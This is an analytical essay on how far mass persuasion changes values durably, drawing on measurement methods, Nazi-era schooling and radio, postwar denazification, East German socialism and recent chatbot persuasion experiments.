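# How much lasting value change mass persuasion can produce

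## What counts as lasting value change and how it is measured

Mass persuasion is communication meant to change the views of a large population without force or payment. Governments have tried it through schools and radio, and campaigners through advertising and drama. Conversational AI systems now offer another way to do it. Scholars have disagreed for a century about how much it achieves, and especially about whether it can change people's values permanently. The American journalist Walter Lippmann argued in 1922 that citizens had little defence against powerful persuaders, because democracy requires them to have opinions on matters they have not experienced directly. Survey researchers who followed American voters through presidential campaigns in the 1940s reached nearly the opposite conclusion. After months of campaigning, most people were more convinced of what they had thought at the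 start, and very few changed party. *Persuasion* (DellaVigna and Gentzkow, 2009) describes how the resulting belief in "minimal effects" dominated research for decades, until better-designed studies found larger effects on voting. Some of the disagreement persists because researchers measure different outcomes, such as votes, opinions of candidates and values, and a campaign may change one without changing the others.

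### Values, attitudes, norms and behaviour

A value is a broad and stable view of what is good, right or worth pursuing, which guides many particular opinions. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz designed the values questions of the European Social Survey, a long-running poll across many countries. His *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (2023) describes values as beliefs tied closely to feeling, which refer to desirable goals such as equality or security and serve as standards for judging people, actions and policies. People rank their values, and the trade-offs between them guide what they do. Going to church, for example, may express tradition and conformity at the expense of hedonism and stimulation. A value such as honesty applies at work, in sport and in politics, whereas an attitude is a favourable or unfavourable view of one particular thing, such as a policy,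 a party or a group.

Values, attitudes, factual beliefs, perceived norms and behaviour can change separately, as a study of married women's employment in Saudi Arabia shows. A man's commitment to tradition in family life is a value, and his view on whether women should work outside the home is an attitude. If he thinks that a mother's job harms her children, he holds a factual belief, which evidence could in principle correct. His idea of what other men approve of is a perceived norm, and whether he helps his wife look for a job is behaviour. *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020) found that the vast majority of young married Saudi men privately supported women working outside the home but substantially underestimated how many similar men agreed with them. When the researchers corrected this misperception for a randomly chosen group, those men became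 more willing to sign their wives up for a job-matching service, at some cost to themselves. Four months later, their wives were more likely to have applied and interviewed for a job. The perceived norm changed and behaviour followed, but most of the men already held the favourable attitude, and nothing suggests that their values changed.

Measuring an attitude also doesn't reveal the value behind it, since a person can approve of women working and still hold quite traditional views of the family. *Perceptions of Norms about Working Mothers*, a later survey of male and female students at King Saud University in Riyadh, largely reproduced the finding that people underestimate support for women's employment. But the answers to three further questions, about how a woman's job affects her family, followed a markedly different pattern.

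Most research on persuasion nonetheless measures attitudes. According to Schwartz, survey researchers agree in principle that values lie deeper than attitudes, but they usually measure values through sets of attitude questions about religion, work or politics, partly because they lack a theory of basic values and an instrument based on it. Attitude questions are also more practical. A question about one policy takes seconds, whereas Schwartz's earlier questionnaire asks people to rate 56 values, which is too long for a general survey and hard for respondents with little schooling.

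The shortcut can mislead, because people with different values may give the same answer. Someone who names free speech as the most important goal for the country may be tolerant, or may belong to an intolerant fringe group that fears the government. Answers also change with circumstances. In one widely used four-question test of "materialist" values, replacing the item on rising prices with one on creating jobs substantially changes how many people count as materialists, and the direction depends on whether unemployment or inflation is the main problem at the time. Schwartz calls it "hazardous" to infer basic values from such items. The alternative is to ask many questions across many areas of life and look for a consistent pattern, but few persuasion studies do this.

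Few experiments have tried to change people's values directly. In *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks*, Russo, Danioni and colleagues (2022) searched five databases and found 14 articles reporting 25 experiments, most of them on university students. They concluded that values are "relatively stable, but not immutable". But the review covers voluntary change by people working through a task, which is quite different from a broadcast to a whole country.

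A paper's title can refer to values when the study measured attitudes. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. A chatbot then tried to make them stricter or more lenient about some of these acts, and on average their ratings moved the way it pushed. Their views of how severely to punish the same acts moved little and inconsistently. The researchers point out that the chatbot had instructions to target only the immorality ratings, and that punishment involves a separate judgement. Even so, the experiment measured attitudes towards specific acts, whereas a change in a broad value such as fairness ought to show up in judgements that the chatbot never discussed.

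Measuring behaviour can't simply replace measuring attitudes either. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had AI models talk with British adults about real petitions. In the larger of two studies, the conversations raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The researchers tried several versions of the conversation, and the ones that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. One study had 15 versions and the other had eight, so a modest link could have gone undetected. Further analysis suggested that the results differed because attitudes moved mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. Political action may therefore increase without anyone changing their mind.

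### Units and the persuasion rate

If support for a policy rises from 50 to 55 percent, it has risen by five percentage points. Researchers also use percentage points for average shifts on a scale from 0 to 100, but the meaning is looser there because a five-point shift can come from everyone moving slightly or from a few people moving a long way.

Many studies use other scales, so researchers convert effects into standard deviations, a measure of how widely answers are spread. In the second petition study of Hackenburg and colleagues, support for the petitions rose by 0.15 standard deviations. If opinions follow the usual bell curve, a shift of that size moves a person from the middle of the range past about 6 percent of the others. When answers lie close together, a small shift can look large in this unit. In the largest comparison by Teng and colleagues, the push towards leniency lowered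 ratings by half a point on a nine-point scale, or about 0.8 standard deviations, which is conventionally considered large.

Neither unit takes account of how many people met the message, or of how many agreed with it beforehand. Stefano DellaVigna and Ethan Kaplan devised the persuasion rate for this purpose, in a study of the arrival of Fox News on American cable television. It estimates the share of people reached, among those not already convinced, whom a message moves:

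persuasion rate = (difference in outcome ÷ difference in exposure) ÷ share not already convinced

An invented example shows the steps. A broadcast reaches 40 percent of people in one region and, through stray reception, 10 percent in another. Support for the broadcaster's cause stands at 52 percent in the first region and 50.5 percent in the second, and half the public would have supported it anyway. The difference in outcome is 1.5 points and the difference in exposure is 30 points, which gives 0.05. Dividing by the half of the public still open to persuasion gives 0.10, a persuasion rate of 10 percent. The same figures, counted in people:

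| Invented example, per 100 people | Broadcast region | Comparison region |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters without any broadcast | 50 | 50 |
| Reached by the broadcast | 40 | 10 |
| Reached and not already convinced | 20 | 5 |
| Won over (10 percent of the row above) | 2 | 0.5 |
| Supporters in total | 52 | 50.5 |

Persuasion rates vary widely in real cases. DellaVigna and Gentzkow calculate a rate of 13.4 percent for a 1920s experiment in which a reminder card raised voter registration from 33 to 42 percent. For a 1998 election in New Haven, Connecticut, they calculate 15.6 percent for doorstep visits urging people to vote and 1 percent for mailed cards with the same content.

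The persuasion rate can be high even when the population changes very little. In an example from the same two economists, letters raise turnout by only one percentage point, yet the persuasion rate is 50 percent, because only a tenth of voters received a letter and four fifths would have voted anyway. Estimating how much a whole society will change therefore also requires the take-up, the share of people offered a message who attend to it.

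The formula also works properly only if the message drives nobody away. Jun and Lee (2024), in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-in-Differences*, call this the assumption of no backlash. Suppose that a message wins over six people in a hundred and repels four. The formula credits the message with only the net gain of two. Jun and Lee show that this result is a lower bound on the share persuaded, but it leaves out the four who moved the other way. But their earlier paper, *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion*, warns that the rate as researchers commonly compute it often overstates the true causal effect. Small differences between the rates of two studies therefore mean little. The rate also counts people who switch from no to yes, usually in behaviour such as voting or buying, and does not measure how long the switch lasts.

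### Research designs

All these measures need a comparison with people who did not receive the message, and the quality of that comparison determines how far a study's results can be trusted. Randomized experiments give the clearest evidence of cause. Researchers randomly choose who receives the message, so the groups are alike on average. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments* explains that a difference in the groups' answers then reflects the difference in treatment plus some random noise. But experimenters rarely control what people see and hear for more than a few weeks, and they cannot randomly assign children to grow up under a dictatorship.

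For longer and larger campaigns, researchers look for situations that resemble an experiment. Governments often introduce a policy in some provinces before others, so researchers can compare how much opinion changed in the early provinces with how much it changed over the same period in provinces that didn't yet have the policy. Jun and Lee use this method to study a reform of the school curriculum in China. The comparison is valid only if opinion in the two groups of provinces would have moved in parallel without the policy, which is doubtful wherever the government chose the early provinces for their politics.

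Researchers can also compare places that receive a broadcast with places that, by accident, do not. A hill may block a transmitter's signal from one village but not the next, or a cable company may add a channel in one town years before its neighbour for reasons that have little to do with local politics. Hilly places may also be poorer and more remote, so researchers have to adjust for such differences, but they can adjust only for those they have measured.

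Comparisons of cohorts can measure value change over the longest periods. A cohort is a group of people born in the same span of years, who experienced the same events at the same age. If a regime imposed a new curriculum in a certain year, pupils who had just left school missed it and slightly younger pupils were taught it, so a survey can look for a difference between the two groups half a century later. But the younger group also experienced wars, shortages and jobs at a different stage of life, which could also explain a difference. Comparison with a similar population that never had the curriculum helps to separate these influences.

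### Hidden views, obliging answers and short follow-ups

People surveyed under a dictatorship may answer out of fear. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term preference falsification for expressing a view in public that differs from one's private view. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), he models each person as weighing the social rewards of siding with the government or the opposition against the discomfort of denying their own opinion. The rewards of joining a side grow with its apparent size. A government that most people hate can therefore look secure for years, until a small shock persuades a few to speak out, which makes it easier for the next few to do so. A CIA study described Iran as an island of stability in September 1977, 16 months before the Shah left the country. Kuran's *Now out of Never* (1991) gives the same explanation for the sudden collapse of communist rule in Eastern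 Europe in 1989.

High approval under such a regime is poor evidence that indoctrination (sustained one-sided teaching by an authority that limits rival views) has worked. It is not evidence of failure either, since Kuran's 1989 model takes private views as given rather than explaining where they come from. He has also argued that falsified opinion distorts public debate, and that the distorted debate in time shapes what people privately think. After a regime falls, its former supporters have a motive to hide their views. Secret ballots help, as do list experiments, in which respondents report only how many statements on a list they agree with. Half receive a list with the sensitive statement added, and the difference between the two groups' average counts gives the share who endorse it.

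In free societies the more common worry is demand effects, which de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, define as distortions that arise when participants try to please the experimenter by confirming the hypothesis. They judge the likely impact to be limited. In the most direct test, *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) repeated five well-known experiments with more than 12,000 respondents and told some of them what the researchers expected to find. This did not change the results, and even offering money for the expected answer made no detectable difference across the experiments as a whole.

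*How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025), a field experiment during the 2024 American elections, used another method to check whether participants' wish to look good had produced the results. Official records showed that 28 percent of participants had falsely claimed to have voted. If a wish to look good had produced the results, the effects should have been larger among these people than among the rest, but they were nearly identical.

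This reassurance applies best to online questionnaires that people fill in alone. An interviewer gives cues that a web page does not, so face-to-face studies in villages or schools remain more exposed to the problem. Doubts also remain about asking people the same question before and after a message. *Repeated Measure Designs in Survey Experiments* notes that an influential defence of this practice rests on only six experiments, all with convenience samples of people fairly used to answering surveys.

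The most common weakness is a short follow-up. Teng and colleagues use "lasting" in their title to describe changes measured in a second survey after 14 to 16 days, which 47 of the 53 participants completed. Surveying the same people again can also make a change look more durable than it is, if they remember their earlier answer and want to seem consistent. Mummolo and Peterson mention one research team that asked its main question only in the final survey for this reason.

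When a study measures an effect twice, the retained share is the fraction of the immediate effect that remains at the later date. It applies only to the period the study covers. An effect that keeps 60 percent of its size after one month might stay at that level for decades, or it might keep shrinking at the same monthly rate, which would leave less than 1 percent after a year.

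## Schools, youth groups and radio in Nazi Germany

From 1933 to 1945 the German state taught a generation that Jews were an inferior and dangerous race. Many of these people were still alive in 1996 and 2006, when Germans were asked about Jews in a national survey, so researchers can see what remained of the teaching after half a century. The survey measures only attitudes towards Jews, but the Nazis also wanted to instil broader values such as militarism and obedience to a leader.

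### What children met

Racial teaching ran through the whole curriculum, from biology to mathematics. *Taught to hate* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015) quotes an exercise that described Jews as aliens, gave their number in 1933 (499,682) and the country's population (66,060,000), and asked pupils to calculate the percentage, which is less than 1 percent.

The teaching continued after school. As Voigtländer and Voth describe in *(Re-) Shaping Hatred* (2012), the regime banned all youth organisations but its own in 1933, and by 1936 had made membership compulsory for every child it classed as Aryan. Children joined at ten and moved at 14 to the Hitler Youth or its counterpart for girls. The official handbook for instructing the Hitler Youth gave 45 of its 105 pages to racial ideology. Joseph Goebbels's Propaganda Ministry controlled newspapers, books, film and radio. Among its films, *Jud Süß*,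 a costume drama about an eighteenth-century Jewish financier, was a box-office hit, but the cruder *Der ewige Jude* ("The Eternal Jew") failed.

The regime backed its indoctrination with terror. It organised a boycott of Jewish shops in April 1933 and drove Jews out of the civil service, the law and medicine. In November 1938 its supporters attacked synagogues across the country, and large-scale deportations to the east followed from 1941, by which time most German Jews had emigrated. Children therefore saw adults act on what their teachers said, rarely heard anyone contradict it, and had fewer and fewer Jewish neighbours whose company might have made them doubt it. No study can separate the effect of the messages from the effect of the terror, because every German child experienced both.

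### Attitudes half a century later

The main evidence comes from *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany* (Voigtländer and Voth, 2015). The study uses the 1996 and 2006 rounds of the German General Social Survey, limited to the roughly 5,300 respondents, from 264 towns and cities, whose parents and grandparents were German. Respondents answered seven questions about Jews on a seven-point scale, which the researchers arranged so that 7 was always the most hostile answer. Four questions were about whether Jews have too much influence in the world, whether they are partly responsible for their own persecution, whether they exploit their status as victims, and whether the respondent felt ashamed of German crimes against them. The other three were about equal rights for Jews, having a Jewish neighbour and a Jew marrying into the family.

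They built two measures from the answers. The broad measure averages all seven for each person. The narrow one counts "committed" anti-Semites, who gave a 6 or 7 to each of the questions about influence, responsibility for persecution and exploitation of victimhood. About 4 percent of respondents met this definition. Hostility on single questions was much more common. For example, 21.5 percent leaned against equal rights for Jews.

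Younger Germans were generally less anti-Semitic than older ones, but people born in the 1930s were an exception. They were 5.8 percentage points more likely to be committed anti-Semites than everyone else, of whom 3.6 percent were. Their average anti-Semitism score was 0.35 points higher than the other cohorts' mean of 3.15. That is about 0.3 standard deviations, since the paper's conversions imply a standard deviation of a little over one point.

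The size of the gap depends on the comparison:

| Group compared | Extra share of committed anti-Semites | Higher average score (scale of 1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Born 1930–39, against all other cohorts | 5.8 points | 0.35 |
| Born 1930–39, against others born before 1950 | 3.9 points | 0.20 |
| Born 1920–39, against all other cohorts | 4.4 points | 0.37 |

The figures in the middle row are probably the fairest. The researchers adjusted for sex, education, views of the economy and town size, but not for age. Many people in the "all other cohorts" group grew up in the 1960s and 1970s, when attitudes were changing for other reasons. Leaving out everyone born after 1950 removes much of that difference, and reduces the effect on committed anti-Semitism by a third and the effect on the average score by over two fifths.

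The result for committed anti-Semites also rests on few people. Respondents born in the 1930s made up about 17 percent of the sample, and fewer than one in ten of them, roughly 75 people, met the definition. The confidence interval around the 3.9-point estimate is therefore wide, from about 1.4 to 6.3 points. The average score is less fragile because it uses everyone's answers.

These figures also give a rough persuasion rate. If everyone born in the 1930s received the message and nobody else did, the rate is 5.8 divided by the 96.4 percent not already convinced, or 6 percent. The regime would then have turned about one child in 17 into a committed anti-Semite for life. The assumption is crude, since older Germans lived under the same propaganda, and the calculation leaves out people whom the teaching made somewhat more hostile but not extreme.

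### The missing men of the 1920s

If Nazi teaching caused the difference, people born in the 1920s should show it at least as strongly as those born in the 1930s, because they spent more years in Nazi schools and youth groups. Their average scores are higher than normal for both men and women, but the share of committed anti-Semites is higher only among the women.

Voigtländer and Voth attribute this to the war. Many young fanatics volunteered for the Waffen-SS, the combat branch of the SS, which suffered especially heavy casualties, so the most committed men of that generation were less likely to live long enough to answer a survey. They checked this against records of local anti-Semitism, such as attacks on synagogues and letters to the Nazi newspaper *Der Stürmer*. In places with more such activity, fewer men born in the 1920s survived to enter the sample. *Hysteresis and Selection in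 the Rise of Fascism* (Bosshart, Deter and colleagues, 2026) adds some support from nearly complete records of Nazi Party membership. SS members were younger than other party members and, judging by their membership portraits, more fanatical.

The account is plausible and fits the fact that the gap appears only among men and only on the measure of extremism. But the researchers proposed it to explain a result they had not expected, and they had no information on the views of the men who died. If they are right, the surveys understate the teaching's effect, because many of the people it had influenced most were killed in the war.

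### Where prejudice was already common

Parties whose main aim was to restrict the rights of Jews had competed in German elections since the 1890s. They never won a large share of the national vote, but in some districts they won more than 40 percent. Voigtländer and Voth compared the parties' average results between 1890 and 1912 with survey answers from people living in the same towns a century later.

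The gap between people born in the 1930s and everyone else was wider in towns where these parties had done well. For committed anti-Semitism, the gap was 4.3 percentage points in towns where the parties had won no votes, and it grew by about four points for every ten points of the vote they had averaged. The researchers conclude that indoctrination worked best where it could build on existing prejudice, but their figures also show a substantial effect in towns where the parties had won no votes. Some of these zero vote shares are uncertain, because the parties didn't put up candidates everywhere and the main analysis counts their absence as no support.

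In their 2012 paper, Voigtländer and Voth found that the cohort effect was also smaller in towns where more people had voted for Social Democrats and Communists in the 1920s. In the towns where the left had been strongest, people born between 1920 and 1939 scored only about 0.1 points above others, a difference that could be due to chance. Parents and neighbours who rejected the Nazis may have protected children from what schools taught them.

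The researchers also measured each town's exposure to propaganda outside school by counting radio subscribers, cinema seats and Nazi Party members per head. None of these predicted how much more anti-Semitic the Nazi-era cohorts were. The researchers infer, by elimination, that schools and youth groups produced most of the effect. They could not test this directly, because schools and youth groups reached children everywhere, which left no town without them for comparison. Nor could they test the effect of anything else that all German children shared.

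### Radio before and after the Nazis controlled it

Radio does allow a proper comparison, because reception varied from place to place and control of the stations changed. German stations avoided politics until 1929. The governments of the Weimar Republic, the democracy that preceded Hitler, then began to broadcast political news and speeches in their own favour, and gave the Nazis almost no airtime. Hitler became chancellor on 30 January 1933 and took over the stations. He had never spoken on air before, but did so 16 times in the five weeks before the election of 5 March.

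Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues (2015), in *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany*, estimated radio signal strength in more than 900 districts from the transmitters' location and power and the terrain. They compared changes in the Nazi vote between districts with better and worse reception, adjusting for region, population, occupations and earlier election results. Transmitters stood near big cities, so the districts with good reception were not a random sample. As a check, they looked at the 1928 election, when radio was still apolitical, and found no relation between signal strength and the Nazi vote.

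While the Weimar governments controlled radio, it reduced the Nazi vote. Adena and colleagues estimate that without radio the party would have won 22.3 percent of the vote in September 1930 instead of 18.2 percent. After the Nazis took over, radio increased their vote. They would have won an estimated 41.0 percent without it in March 1933 instead of 43.9 percent. Radio also seems to have increased party membership. The researchers attribute 58 percent of those who joined between February and May 1933 to the broadcasts, though they had membership data for only 613 districts.

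The persuasion rates are 36.8 percent for the 1930 message, which urged people not to vote for extremists, and 9.8 percent for the 1933 message, which urged them to vote for the Nazis. Both figures assume that four voters listened to each subscribed set. The Nazi campaign was less effective, possibly because it was shorter and aimed mainly at poor workers, few of whom owned a radio. Another possible reason is that it is easier to talk people out of supporting a party than into it, since they can stay at home instead of voting for another party.

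The reversal is better evidence about lasting change than either rate. Adena and colleagues conclude that about a month of Nazi broadcasting undid the effect of four years of pro-Weimar radio, so the earlier broadcasts did not protect listeners from Nazi propaganda once the Nazis controlled the radio. The Nazis were also arresting Communist leaders and attacking Social Democratic meetings at the time, but this affects the estimate only if the violence was worse where reception was better.

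After 1933, elections no longer showed what people thought, so Adena and colleagues instead counted anti-Semitic letters to *Der Stürmer* between 1935 and 1938 and Jews deported up to 1942. They treat the deportations as a sign of local hostility because most Gestapo cases against Jews began with denunciations by ordinary Germans. Cities where the radio signal was one standard deviation stronger had 21 percent more deportations and 22 percent more letters. Attacks on synagogues in November 1938 were not clearly related to radio, perhaps because the party organised them.

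These averages combine opposite reactions. Because local hostility can persist for centuries, the researchers identified places with little tradition of anti-Semitism by looking at the Black Death of 1348 to 1350, when many German towns massacred their Jews. In cities that had attacked their Jews at that time, the effect of radio was roughly three times the average. In cities where Jews had lived without a massacre, a signal one standard deviation stronger was associated with 28 percent fewer deportations and 45 percent fewer letters.

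Adena and colleagues suggest that listeners who knew the broadcasts were false came to think worse of the regime, and that some may have become more willing to hide Jews. They also conclude that at least part of radio's effect came from changing people's views, whether toward the propaganda or against it. Broadcasts might have encouraged denunciation just by signalling that nobody would be punished for it, but such a signal could not have made people less hostile to Jews.

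The evidence for this backlash depends heavily on the medieval measure. When the researchers instead classified places by their vote for an extreme nationalist party in 1924, radio generally had no effect in the least receptive quarter. They argue, reasonably, that a low vote for one party doesn't show an absence of anti-Semitism. But a massacre six centuries earlier is also a very indirect measure of what people in the 1930s believed, and other differences between these cities could have influenced how many Jews were deported.

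Radio therefore affected what adults did in the 1930s, but local radio ownership did not predict the beliefs that children of that time held in old age. These findings are compatible, because temporary encouragement may be enough to get someone to denounce a neighbour or write to a newspaper. Broadcasts could have provided it without adding anything permanent to what children were already learning at school.

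### Other explanations for the cohort difference

People born in the 1930s differed from other Germans in more than their schooling. They spent their childhood in a war, often without a father, and many went hungry after it. This hardship might have made them more hostile towards outsiders, regardless of what they were taught at school.

In a partial test in the 2012 paper, Voigtländer and Voth compared survey answers with the amount of rubble and the share of destroyed homes in each city to see whether people had believed Nazi claims that Jews were behind the Allied bombing. Neither measure was related to later anti-Semitism, even among people born between 1920 and 1939. This counts against bombing as the cause, but the test didn't cover the loss of a parent, hunger or flight from the east. Bombing also displaced many people, so some answered the survey in a different city from the one where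 they had lived through the war.

The pattern of the results is better evidence against the hardship explanation. The effect was larger where anti-Semitic parties had been popular and smaller where the left had been strong, but a hungry or fatherless childhood should produce much the same resentment everywhere. Voth and Voigtländer (2012) report in *Hatred transformed* that Germans born between 1925 and 1934 were much more anti-Semitic than their age and general dislike of foreigners would predict. Hardship should have increased their hostility to foreigners in general.

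The size of the difference is less certain. In one analysis in the 2012 paper, which adjusts for age, general xenophobia and right-wing views, people born between 1920 and 1939 scored 0.13 to 0.16 points higher on a seven-point scale than those born after 1959. People born between 1940 and 1959 scored 0.07 to 0.09 points higher than those born after 1959. This leaves a difference of less than 0.1 points that is specific to Jews and to the Nazi-era generation. The adjustment probably removes too much, because Nazi schools also taught contempt for other races, so some of the general xenophobia may itself be a result of the teaching.

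Age is a more serious problem for the claim that schools were responsible. Someone born in 1939 was six at most when the regime fell and had barely started school. The Nazi youth organisations took children from the age of ten, so anyone born after the spring of 1935 was too young, and nearly half of the 1930s cohort never joined. Voigtländer and Voth grouped birth years differently in 2012 and found that about 7 percent of people born between 1935 and 1944 were committed anti-Semites, roughly the same share as among those born in the two decades before. The oldest people in the 1935 to 1944 group had about four years of Nazi schooling, and most of the group had none.

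In reply, Voigtländer and Voth cite psychological studies in which preschool children favour their own group and dislike others. They also cite the memoirs of Alfons Heck, a former Hitler Youth leader, who recalled absorbing nationalist instruction daily at the age of five or six. The studies show that small children can acquire prejudice, but they do not show that it lasts until the age of sixty. Parents are a likelier source of prejudice for the youngest, as the 2012 paper suggests, since many of those parents had spent their own youth or early adulthood under Nazi rule. The evidence better supports the claim that growing up in Nazi society had a lasting effect than the narrower claim that lessons did.

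Differences in honesty between age groups could also distort the comparison. Anti-Semitism became taboo in Germany after 1945, and some respondents surely hid their views from the interviewer. But if older people were just more candid, those born before 1920 should have given the most hostile answers, and they did not.

The surveys also cannot show how strong the effect was at its height, because by 1996 the respondents had lived for half a century in states that officially condemned what they had learned as children. The break with Nazism was less sharp than that suggests, since 94 percent of judges and prosecutors in Bavaria in 1951 were former Nazis. The measurements closest to the peak come from two surveys by the American military government. German History in Documents and Images' *OMGUS Survey on Antisemitism in the American Zone (December 1946)* classed 21 percent of people in the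 zone as anti-Semites and another 18 percent as intense anti-Semites. German History in Documents and Images' *OMGUS Survey of Prejudice and Anti-Semitism (April 1948)* reports that about a third of respondents fell into the two categories, and that anti-Semitism was especially pronounced among young people who had grown up entirely under the Nazis.

That last finding is valuable because it shows the generational difference soon after the war, before fading memory and early deaths could obscure it. But the Americans used different questions and a different definition of an anti-Semite, so dividing the 1996 figures by the 1946 figures would not give the share that persisted. Respondents also had good reason to hide their opinions from an occupying army, and no comparable survey exists from before 1933.

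### Re-education in the occupation zones

After the war, the Allies attempted mass persuasion of their own. In a programme known as denazification, they licensed newspapers, rewrote school curricula and removed Nazis from public office. Each occupying power did this differently in its own zone, and Voigtländer and Voth compared the zones to study which approach worked.

The Americans ran the most ambitious denazification programme. It affected a quarter of the population in their zone, and they made many Germans visit concentration camps or watch films about the Holocaust. They punished minor offenders quickly and left the most serious cases until last, when the need for experienced staff had already weakened the effort. By 1948, more than 80 percent of the civil servants they had dismissed were back in their posts. German support for denazification in the American zone fell from 57 percent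 in 1946 to 17 percent in 1949. In one rural district of Bavaria, the local head of government and his associate stamped every questionnaire to say that nothing was known against the person.

British officials thought mass arrests and mass re-education impractical, and concentrated on removing powerful Nazis. Germans in their zone generally wanted them to be stricter. The Soviet authorities cared mainly about establishing Communist control. They thoroughly purged tainted judges and senior officials, but encouraged ordinary Nazi Party members who had not committed serious crimes to join the Communists.

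Half a century later, people in the former British zone scored 0.35 points lower on the seven-point scale than people in the former American zone, and people in the former Soviet zone scored 0.33 points lower. The French zone, where the sample includes few towns, did not differ clearly from the American one. Committed anti-Semites made up 6.7 percent of respondents in the American zone, 7.6 percent in the French, 3.9 percent in the British and 3.0 percent in the Soviet. The gaps in average scores barely changed when the researchers adjusted for votes for the Nazis before 1933, but narrowed by about a third when they adjusted for votes for the older anti-Semitic parties. Voigtländer and Voth conclude that the American programme provoked a backlash because Germans considered it unfair, while the more limited British programme won enough support to change minds.

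This is a much weaker inference than the one about birth cohorts. There were only four zones, and they differed in religion, industry and local politics as well as in how the occupiers behaved. Differences within a zone could also be far larger than those between zones. The regions with the lowest and highest average scores in the country, Middle Franconia (2.52) and Lower Bavaria (4.61), are both in Bavaria and were both in the American zone.

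To make the comparison fairer, the researchers looked only at towns within 100 kilometres of the border between the British and American zones. In two versions of this test, the British side still scored 0.35 to 0.38 points lower. In another, limited to towns where anti-Semitic parties had stood for election before the First World War, the gap fell to 0.13 points and could have arisen by chance.

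The British zone's advantage is as large as the 0.35 points that separate people born in the 1930s from other Germans. Older regional differences probably account for much of it, since it is hard to believe that a few years of milder denazification changed attitudes as much as a childhood under the Nazis did. The low scores in the Soviet zone are even harder to interpret, because the zone became East Germany, where people spent the next forty years under a government with its own programme of indoctrination.

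## Forty years of socialist rule in East Germany

The Soviet zone became the German Democratic Republic in 1949. Its ruling Socialist Unity Party taught Marxism-Leninism through schools, newspapers and television, and ran nearly the whole economy. The regime collapsed in 1989, and in October 1990 East Germany joined the Federal Republic and adopted its institutions.

Researchers see this sequence as similar to an experiment because one population shared a state until 1945, lived under two systems for four decades and then shared a state again. If the two halves were alike before the division, West Germans' views show roughly what East Germans would have thought without socialism. Researchers could also question both groups after the secret police had gone, which reduces preference falsification. But the comparison measures the combined effect of everything that differed between the two states,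 including wages, shortages and job security as well as propaganda.

### Support for state provision

In *Good bye Lenin (or not?)*, Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln (2006) used the German Socio-Economic Panel, which surveys the same households every year. In 1997 and 2002, interviewers asked who should be responsible for the financial security of five groups: the unemployed, the sick, families, the old and people needing care. The five answers ranged from "only the state" to "only private forces", and the researchers counted the two at the state end of the scale as support for state provision. Each question measures an attitude towards one policy, though someone who gives the same answer to all five is probably expressing a broader view.

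In 1997 East Germans were 14.5 to 17 percentage points more likely to favour state provision than West Germans of similar age, income, education and occupation. Economists comparing the two groups had thought that living with an intrusive state might instead turn people towards free markets.

The gap was much wider among older people. On security in old age, it was 3 points among those born after 1975, who were children when the Berlin Wall fell, and 49 points among those born in 1930 or earlier. On unemployment, it was 11 points in the youngest group and 21 in the oldest. Older West Germans favoured a role for the state less than younger ones did, while older East Germans favoured it more. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln conclude that more years under socialism produced a larger effect.

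Some of the gap came from self-interest. The East was poorer after reunification and received large transfers from the West, so its people had good reason to favor redistribution. Adjusting for the transfers each region received shrank the gap by about a quarter.

By 2002 the gap had narrowed by 2.3 to 6.9 points, depending on the question. About two thirds of the narrowing came from individuals changing their minds, and the rest from younger people replacing older ones. Alesina and Fuchs-Schündeln estimated that the gap would disappear 20 to 40 years after reunification if it kept closing at the same speed.

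### The gap in 2017

The gap then closed more slowly. *Good Bye Lenin Revisited* (Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln, 2023) added answers from 2017 to the same questions. On provision for the sick, the gap fell from 17.8 points in 1997 to 11.3 in 2002, but only to 9.8 by 2017. About 55 percent of the 1997 gap therefore remained after two decades, and that first measurement was taken seven years after reunification.

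Only the gap on unemployment continued to narrow significantly after 2002, and at that pace it would have closed by 2025. The gap on the sick would take another 98 years from 2017 to close, and the gap on people needing care would take 208 years. These figures are not reliable as forecasts, but they show that the earlier straight-line estimate was badly wrong.

Bondar and Fuchs-Schündeln also looked separately at the 2,327 people who had answered in all three years. The East Germans among them did not change significantly relative to West Germans after 2002. More West Germans favoured state provision in 2017 than in 1997 on all five questions, so some of the convergence came from West Germans moving towards the East German view rather than from East Germans abandoning it.

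According to *How to explain the German East–West divide*, East and West Germans no longer differ on whether democracy is legitimate in general. East Germans are still less satisfied with how it works and trust state institutions less. Researchers commonly attribute this to a feeling that the East has been at a disadvantage since reunification. If they are right, the remaining difference comes from the years after 1990.

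### Differences older than the regime

The comparison depends on the two populations having been alike in 1945, and Becker, Mergele and Woessmann (2020), in *The Separation and Reunification of Germany*, show that they were not. The Allies agreed on the border in September 1944, and they drew it along the existing boundaries of German states and provinces, which had their own histories. Using county records from the 1920s, the economists found large differences between the two sides:

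| Before the division (percent) | Later West Germany | Later East Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Blue-collar workers in the labour force, 1925 | 35.6 | 47.4 |
| Communist vote, December 1924 | 5.0 | 9.9 |
| Vote for all left-wing parties, December 1924 | 25.4 | 40.6 |
| Protestants in the population, 1925 | 49 | 91 |

The gap in the Communist vote was even wider, at nearly seven points, among counties within 100 kilometres of the future border, so comparing neighbouring places does not solve the problem.

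About a fifth of the East German population moved west before the regime built the Berlin Wall in 1961. Those who left were more likely than locals in the West to be self-employed or white-collar workers, and 61 percent of them had more than basic schooling, compared with 39 percent of the locals. In surveys after reunification, they wanted a smaller role for the state than other West Germans did. Their departure distorted the comparison between East and West Germans because it removed sceptics of socialism from the East and added them to the West.

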